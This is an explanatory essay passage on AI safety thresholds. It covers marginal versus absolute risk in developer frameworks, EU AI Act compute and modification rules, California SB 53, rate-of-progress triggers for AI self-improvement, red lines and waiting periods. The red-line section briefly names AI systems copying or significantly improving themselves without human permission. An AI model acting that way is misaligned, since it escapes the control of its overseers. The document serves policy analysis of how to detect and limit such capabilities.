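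A fixed ceiling on total risk favours whoever releases first. If the first developer uses half the allowed risk, the second has to meet a stricter standard for an equally risky model. One remedy would be to make earlier developers tighten their safeguards too, but that would impose new conditions on models people already use.

Limiting each model's absolute risk would not necessarily limit the total risk from all models. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds gives the example of aviation regulators, who set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An aircraft must meet that standard however dangerous other aircraft are. But if airlines fly twice as many hours at the same failure rate, the expected number of failures doubles. Similarly, ten AI models that each stay just within an absolute limit could together pose up to about ten times as much risk as one.

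Regulators can set such limits for aircraft because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have much less evidence to work from. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found that none stated acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. Ten of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes in outside risk, such as how capable attackers are. A company that does not track outside risk cannot say with much confidence how much risk its own model adds. However, the study scored written policies, and companies may do more in practice.

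### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case where another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
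- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. The last condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming weaker than its rival's, but this is a weak requirement if the rival is very careless. If the rival's model refused half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet this condition by refusing 51 per cent, even if it had previously refused 99 per cent. The condition about overall risk therefore matters a great deal, but OpenAI does not say whether it would measure the increase from before or after the rival's release. If it measured from after the release, weakening its own safeguards might seem to add very little risk.

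OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under this provision. When it slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it explained that it was making its requirements stricter. Even without such an adjustment, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the baseline risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds whenever they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement.

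Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the comparison part of the ordinary decision to release a model. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, for instance if that protection matches what other developers give comparable models.

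These provisions do not themselves require Google DeepMind to announce that it relied on a comparison, or to stay ahead of its rivals. The company also does not appear to have said publicly that a particular release depended on such a comparison. It is stricter about models that can automate AI research. Its list of considerations for releasing these models does not include rivals' models, although it may still compare security.

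### When Anthropic promises to delay

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues) if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to remain more cautious than that developer and to call for government action.

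Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, part of the wider rewrite of February 2026, instead sets out when competitors' conduct commits Anthropic to do more. In the current text, version 3.4, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
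| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

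Neither promise to delay covers the case where one competitor is about to build a highly capable model and cannot show that the model is safe. A company is also most likely to argue in this case that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Anthropic says, however, that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the table leaves out.

The first promise is also hard to apply because it requires clear evidence about models that competitors may be keeping secret. Anthropic has told investors that it met the research threshold but has not said that any single model crossed it, so it is unclear whether the promise took effect.

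Anthropic has separate rules for using marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, discuss the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

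In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Including marginal risk does not mean that Anthropic needed the marginal argument to justify its decisions.

### Why a developer might look at what others do

Refusing a dangerous request prevents little harm if the person can easily get the same answer from another model. Refusals may also block legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them.

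A developer that is stricter than its rivals may also lose influence. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would fall behind and be less able to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

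Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was giving up a commitment because of a problem it expected. It also says its earlier policy aimed for acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. Given the clause in version 2, that overstates the change. The argument about influence is plausible but hard to test. Several companies could each believe that AI would be safer if they stayed at the front, and they can't all be right about which of them should lead.

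The point about refusals is stronger when people can download the rival model, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems, and a downloadable model fits that description. A model that runs on a rival's own computers fits it less well, since the rival could still add safeguards or withdraw it.

### When every developer can cite the others

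Suppose ten companies sell equally capable models, and a criminal needs only one of them to carry out an attack. Withdrawing any one model would not prevent the attack, because nine would remain, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Yet withdrawing all ten would prevent it. This differs from risk creep, in which small increases add up, because every increase after the first model is zero. Even an accurate marginal test cannot detect this shared responsibility when it is applied to one company at a time.

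Adding another unsafe model also makes the existing risk harder to remove. If only one company offers a dangerous ability, it can end the risk by fixing its model. Once a second company offers it, both have to act, and each can cite the other's model as a reason not to.

Calling a capability "already available" can also obscure differences in scale and ease of use. Suppose an attack takes an expert a month with one model and a novice an afternoon with another. Both models make the attack possible, but the second lets far more people attempt it. OpenAI's "net new" test already covers scale, cost and the kind of attacker, and a company could apply the same criteria when comparing its model with a rival's.

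Delaying a release can be useful even if the developer expects an equivalent model from a rival in six months. Anthropic, for example, used the time it gained by withholding Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders repair their software.

### Using both tests

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to know what that baseline is. This would stop a company that made the promise from undercutting the rest, but a careless developer that hadn't made it could still lower the baseline. Total risk could also rise even if everyone kept the promise, because the same safeguards may offer less protection as models become more capable. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question.

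OpenAI's framework uses the tests for different decisions. A comparison with a fixed baseline determines whether a model has a dangerous ability, and a comparison with models already released can affect which safeguards it needs. A model therefore keeps its High rating even if every competitor can do the same things, so the danger stays on record. Anthropic reports absolute and marginal risk together and requires more people to approve a decision that relies heavily on the marginal argument. It sets no level of absolute risk above which that argument is unacceptable.

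A stricter combination would add such a level. In the ten-release example, developers could use marginal risk to decide which safeguards were worthwhile, provided total risk stayed below 110. No company could run this scheme alone, because someone would have to estimate the risk from all developers and divide the allowance among them. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and judged whether the developers' safety arguments were adequate.

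Until someone can do that, a company could publish the level of absolute risk it considers acceptable before it has a model that might exceed that level. Stelling and colleagues observe that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible. A company could still raise its limit after a rival's release, but outsiders would be able to see by how much. This could ease the worry of Williams and Freund that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

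## European Union law: compute limits, modified models and comparison models

A company can change a threshold it sets for itself, but in the European Union, developers of the most capable models also face one set by legislators. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced *general-purpose AI models* (models that can do a wide range of tasks). Officials therefore need a way to decide which models belong in that group and when a modified model counts as a new one.

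The Act is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake.

Developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

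### The line at 10^25 operations

Under the Act, the extra duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For many language models, a good estimate of the total is

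training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The *provider*, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safeguards as grounds for an exception, although they count towards its duty to reduce risks. The line therefore works as a point of departure, above which the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

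The great advantage of this threshold is that providers can tell in advance whether a model will cross it. The guidelines ask them to estimate the total compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission then if necessary. Providers do not have to wait for tests like those that left Anthropic unsure about Claude Opus 4. However, an estimate may be off by 30 per cent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

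The bigger problem is that the link between compute and ability weakens over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, has a similar effect because the provider need not count the operations that trained the large model. The total also excludes computation at run time, so a model can get better results by working longer on each problem without moving closer to the threshold.

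The compute threshold can also cover too many models, because models well behind the leaders cross it as developers spend more on computing. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The European Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, according to its *General FAQ*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had not committed to a change by April.

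Compute still passes the test drawn earlier from the mortgage tax case, but by a smaller margin each year. It works best as a first filter. The Act uses it in roughly this way, because the provider can contest the result and the Commission can add models that the filter missed.

The 10^25 compute limit is a fixed baseline until the Commission changes it, but the definition behind it is not fixed. Under the guidelines, "high-impact" does not refer to a set level of capabilities, and the Commission expects the level to change as models improve. A company that trains a model in 2026 as capable as the best of 2024 could therefore argue that the extra duties should not apply to that model. Accepting this argument would let a small regulator concentrate on the newest risks, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even if newer models are better at it.

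### New versions from the same provider

The Commission considers a model to begin with its large *pre-training* run, the main round of training on a large amount of data. Everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that further development by the original provider never creates a new model. A company that pre-trains once and then releases six better versions legally has one model. If it pre-trains again, it has two, even if the second is hardly better than the first.

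A provider's duties last as long as the model does, so improving the model gradually does not let the provider avoid scrutiny. The provider must keep assessing the model's risks and adding up its training compute. If a model starts at 9 × 10^24 operations and each new version adds 6 × 10^23, the second new version brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold.

Signatories of the code must also update their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, if a change materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. They must complete a full assessment before they can release the changed version. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, even without such a change. The code, like Anthropic's rule on cumulative improvement, measures change from an earlier assessment, but it sets no numerical threshold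 for "materially".

The code also addresses a weakness in OpenAI's framework, whose highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. For cyberattacks and three other kinds of risk, signatories must define risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI would therefore need a level above Critical to follow the code for a model such as Astra.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines extend this deadline to such a model's whole lifecycle. Because every version is treated as the same model, a much more capable version released in late 2026 would seem to get the 2027 deadline too, if the provider built it on the old pre-training run. This could matter a good deal, because developers can turn an existing model into a reasoning model through further training, and Epoch AI linked reasoning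 models to an acceleration in progress.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the extra duties for such models.

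The limit is a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed number of operations would treat the same change differently in small and large models. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the one-third limit at that time, and it promised to judge modifications case by case.

The guidelines do not settle whether the compute used for separate modifications should be added together. For example, if the original model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, another company could modify it four times, using 10^25 operations (25 per cent of the original compute) each time.

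| Modification | If each counts separately | If they count together |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 per cent, below the limit | 25 per cent, below the limit |
| Second | 25 per cent, below the limit | 50 per cent, above the limit |
| Third | 25 per cent, below the limit | 75 per cent, above the limit |
| Fourth | 25 per cent, below the limit | 100 per cent, above the limit |

With separate counting, the company never becomes a provider, even though it has used as much compute as the original developer. With cumulative counting, it becomes one at the second modification, and its later changes count as changes to its own model. Separate counting would be weaker still if "the original" came to mean the previous version, because the four modifications would then count as 25, 20, 17 and 14 per cent instead of 25 per cent each. A chain of four modifications, each using just under a third of the previous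 version's compute, could raise total compute to about 3.2 times the original without crossing the limit.

Cumulative counting fits the purpose of the rule better, since four small modifications can change a model as much as one large one. The Commission could adopt it under its promise to look at each case, but until it does, companies can't be sure how to count. Cumulative counting is harder to apply when four different companies make one change each, because the second would become the provider largely because of the first company's work.

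A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a different limit, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, the first modification alone would exceed this, so a company that knew less about the model would face a stricter limit.

The two compute rules can also leave it unclear who would have to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the systemic risk threshold, but the first company's training stayed below that threshold, and the second company's modification used only 22 per cent of the original compute, which is below the one-third limit. The Commission could still designate the model or find that the change was significant.

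### California's line at 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold is part of the law's definition of a covered model, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by showing that the model is harmless, and officials cannot designate a dangerous model below it.

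SB 53 is clearer than the guidelines about how to add up compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications by the developer. The four modifications in the example would bring the total to 8 × 10^25, still below California's threshold. If the original had taken 6 × 10^25 operations and each modification 1.5 × 10^25, the third modification would push the total over the threshold, to 1.05 × 10^26. Developers must also publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a covered model, but the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially".

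### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The provider compares the two models separately for each kind of risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Other known differences, such as weaker safeguards, must not materially raise the risk either.

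*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe with respect to a given risk, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it need not repeat all the safety work for Sonnet. It could, for instance, skip outside testing of Sonnet for that risk, but it would still have to do its own assessment. The exemption is of little use for a new leading model, because such a model will normally score higher than any earlier one.

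A reference model can qualify without a full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 meets the date condition, although Anthropic had been unable to rule out that it could significantly help novices make biological weapons. The exception treats the models of mid-2025 as an acceptable starting point without requiring anyone to show that they were acceptable. The exception matters less as newer models overtake them.

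A later model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, its provider has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. This seems to prevent a chain in which model B is exempted from parts of the assessment because it resembles model A, and model C because it resembles B. B would not have completed the full assessment, so C would have to be compared with A or another fully assessed model. The allowance for minor increases resembles a tolerance premise, but it does little harm if the reference model stays the same.

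The code's security rules exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is a marginal risk test whose threshold rises with each stronger downloadable model, so providers may leave increasingly capable models of their own unprotected.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, test models and order changes or a recall. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the AI Act had just postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but did not delay these powers.

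The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers and covered copyright and the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

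These powers are only useful if the Commission learns about problems in time. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. If hundreds of models do cross 10^25, 36 people could examine only a few of them closely, and the Commission would have to choose which ones by some measure other than compute.

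## Proposals for fixing the point of comparison

Compute thresholds, such as those in European law, measure the computation used to train a model. Other proposals measure how fast models improve, what they can do, or how soon a company uses a new model to build the next one. The proposals also differ in their baselines.

### A generation of progress in a fifth of the time

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as well as for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by becoming a superhuman research agent. It can also reach it by causing a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, if this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, so it seems to put a generation in 2024 at about 20 weeks. Reaching the threshold has the same consequences as in cybersecurity,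 including a halt to further development.

The year 2024 is a fixed baseline, but the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold would still trigger too late. It takes "several months" to mean six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace bring as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace, and progress made while the pace is still rising brings the essay's total to roughly three years. If "several months" meant three, the 30 months would become 15. The essay largely dismisses the superhuman research agent as a warning, because by then a model could already do AI research better than the best humans.

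Another objection is that nobody could tell when a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated. Even the best-measured trends are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training methods double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent confidence interval), a roughly threefold range. The essay concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the margin of error.

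That seems too pessimistic. If researchers measured two separate periods with that precision, error alone could make one look about twice as fast as the other, but it would rarely make it look five times as fast. A multiple of five is therefore easier to recognise than the doubling in Anthropic's research threshold, where METR's figure of 1.97 left room for argument, but it would give a later warning.

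### Five times the baseline for three months

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a version that outsiders could check. They looked for a threshold that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, and chose the point at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can correspond to the same amount of extra progress. At five times the normal pace, three months bring 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than usual. At twice the normal pace, a year brings 24 months of progress, also 12 more than usual. But a company that doubled its pace and kept it there for a decade would never reach the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding standard as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept.

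Their rule uses scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It counts only models that score higher than everything the same company released before. If Cₙ is the score of the company's nth such model and tₙ is its release date, the rate of improvement is

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

The model crosses the threshold if

rₙ / r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months

where r₀ is the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues would calculate r₀ from a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. A period that moved forward each year would hide a gradual acceleration.

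The three-month condition prevents a single release from triggering the rule just because it came soon after another. A model that scored 2 points more than one released nine days earlier would have a rate of almost 7 points a month, which says little about the company's usual pace. But the condition also means that the rule can never apply to a company that releases a better model every two months. Anterola and colleagues solve this by comparing the new model with the kth model before it:

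rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

The threshold is again five times r₀, and the two models must be at least three months apart. Unless progress is slowing, it is enough to check the smallest k that reaches back three months, since a larger k only adds earlier months, when progress was slower.

Suppose the baseline is 1 point a month and a company releases a model every two months, each scoring 12 points more than the last.

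| Comparison | Gain | Time between models | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the previous model (k = 1) | 12 points | 2 months | 6 points a month | Never triggered, because two months is too short |
| With the model before that (k = 2) | 24 points | 4 months | 6 points a month | Triggered, at six times the baseline |

Under the first rule, the company could have avoided the threshold by splitting each of its four-monthly releases into two. The second rule removes that advantage.

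Because the rule relies on release dates, a company could also avoid triggering it by delaying a release. If the company held back its latest model for a month, the 24 points would be spread over five months, and the rate of 4.8 points a month would be too low to trigger the rule. This works only while the delay keeps growing, because delaying every model by one month leaves the intervals unchanged. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it, so outside auditors might have to establish it.

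They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they compared it with Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days before. The score rose from 145 to 161, or about 43.6 points a year, against a baseline of about 16.4. Mythos Preview was therefore improving on its predecessors at 2.66 times the baseline rate, well short of five. Measured from Opus 4.6, the multiple would be 3.29, but another reading of the chart puts Opus 4.6 at 153 instead of 152, which would lower the multiple to about 2.9. A one-point error in the score of Opus 4.5 would change the multiple only about half as much, because small errors matter less over a longer period.

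The rule does not show why progress sped up. The companies' own thresholds are met only if AI is the cause, and Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power or other inputs also changed. They add that faster progress might justify precautions whatever caused it, since it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. The rule also detects a speedup late by design, because it measures progress a company made before it could use the new model in its research. A company that released nothing in 2024 has no trend of its own from that year, so it would need to use the industry's baseline.

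### Steady progress never triggers a rate rule

A rule based on pace does not account for the total gain across a series of improvements. In the example, a company that improved by 1 point a month would gain 120 points in ten years without triggering the rule, because its rate would still equal the baseline. A company that added 9 points every two months would gain 54 points a year instead of 12, and it would not trigger the rule either, because its pace is only 4.5 times the baseline.

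A rule based on the pace of progress treats the status quo as a process. Such a rule makes sense where the danger is that people have too little time to adapt, since steady progress gives them more time. It makes less sense where the danger comes from a particular ability. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if progress toward it was steady, so a rule for such dangers has to refer to a level of ability.

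The essay on OpenAI's threshold suggests halting development when a model's 50 per cent time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed that level. The essay concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but argues that a concrete commitment matters more than the exact number.

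A model would reach the two-month line even if the pace of progress never changed. The essay expressed hope for about two years to prepare, assuming that time horizons double every three and a half months. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week. Two months is almost nine times as long, so reaching it would take a little over three doublings, or only about 11 months at that rate. METR would also have to measure horizons of that length reliably.

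### Warnings from component abilities

A threshold set at a dangerous ability may come too late, because a model that crosses it is already dangerous. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes looking for the components of such abilities instead. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls these components *precursory capabilities*. Standards bodies would agree on one list of them for the whole industry, perhaps after the Frontier Model Forum had written a first draft.

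Pistillo argues that the thresholds in existing frameworks are too loosely worded to act as triggers. The first version of OpenAI's framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Companies also define their thresholds differently, so outsiders can't easily compare them. A narrower ability should be easier to define and test.

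Testing components separately can also show progress that a test of the whole task would miss. Suppose a model has to succeed at all five stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues model such attacks by multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent |

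A developer that tested only the complete attack would see almost nothing at first and then a steep rise. Testing each stage would show the improvement from 50 to 70 per cent while the whole attack still usually failed.

This approach is weak because some components arrive long before the danger does. In biology, Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score close to the maximum on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the models score about 52 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for experts. A warning tied to either component would already have gone off. In their view, the remaining obstacles for attackers are mostly obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. They would tie a warning to those stages, but nobody has yet published the estimates it would need. They also warn that laboratory automation is making these stages easier.

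A list of components would therefore need updating, but dropping each one as soon as models mastered it would repeat the AI effect. Keeping the old components on the list, with the dates models mastered them, would preserve a fixed baseline.

Pistillo would combine the list with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company would prepare them at set points during development and adjust its safeguards when an argument was weak. It could then explain why a component that models had already mastered did not make the next step unsafe, although somebody would still have to judge the explanation.

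### Red lines

Most capability thresholds allow a company to continue once it has adequate safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a *red line* as marking a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra, with protections, two days after finding that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If that threshold had been a red line, no protections would have been enough to permit the release.

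The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which prominent scientists and politicians signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples included letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. The first concerns a decision people either make or don't, so gradual improvements in AI do not blur it. Gradual improvements can blur the second, because "significantly" has no clear starting point and a model may need permission for less and less of the work.

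Critics object that AI has already passed many of the lines people proposed. In their account, a model acquires the ability that a line describes, its developer releases it, and people argue only afterward about whether the ability counts. Some critics think drawing more lines does harm, since every line that people ignore makes the next one easier to ignore. They would rather have a few lines that governments can enforce. Defenders reply that people breaking a rule is a reason to enforce it, just as a murder is no argument against criminal law, and that people at least learn something when a line is ignored.

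Anthropic's biological weapons threshold supports part of the objection, since hardly anyone outside the company reacted to the doubts about Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's policy specified what to do in case of doubt, and a red line would need a similar provision. Without one, a ban on a capability would apply only after everyone agreed that a model had it, and people who want to continue development have a strong incentive to disagree.

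### What experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, surveyed experts about all these kinds of threshold in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 (44 per cent) took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale.

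| Participants generally agreed | Participants were divided or uncertain |
|---|---|
| Neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone | How to justify a specific threshold |
| Different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes | How many levels there should be |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and governments to enforce them | What role training compute should play |
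| Companies should disclose when a model crosses a threshold | What else companies should do when a model crosses a threshold |

Experts disagreed about compute but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Participants also expected conflicts of interest, since a company that wants to stay below a threshold may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not.

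The survey gives more support to having several kinds of threshold than to any of the proposals here. Its questions may have encouraged that answer, because they did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and some participants raised doubts about that unprompted. The survey also asked about thresholds being quantitative, but this is not on the list of agreed qualities. Experts who want outsiders to verify a threshold may therefore still disagree with Anterola and colleagues about whether it needs a number.

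All the answers predate Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Experts who have followed that case, or Astra's, might now have firmer views on what a company should do after a model crosses a threshold, which was one of their main points of disagreement.

### Waiting before a stronger model helps build the next

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of limit, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development but wants to slow it down enough to manage the risks.

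Amodei's reasoning starts from what is in effect a sorites series. At one end, companies have for years used AI models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei asks for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He then proposes a line that does not depend on how much of the research AI does. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

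A model's age is easier to check than its share of a company's research. A waiting period, unlike a rate rule, also applies when progress is steady. But the company can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait. If time horizons double every 129 days, a model 60 days older than the newest has a horizon about 28 per cent shorter, and one 14 days older has one about 7 per cent shorter. The wait would have more effect if progress sped up. With a doubling every 30 days, a model 60 days older would have a quarter of the newest model's horizon.

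Two forecasts put the resulting delay at a few months. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, which would take much longer waits or additional measures. Lifland favours limits on companies' computing power for AI research, and thinks they should pause that research as soon as possible.

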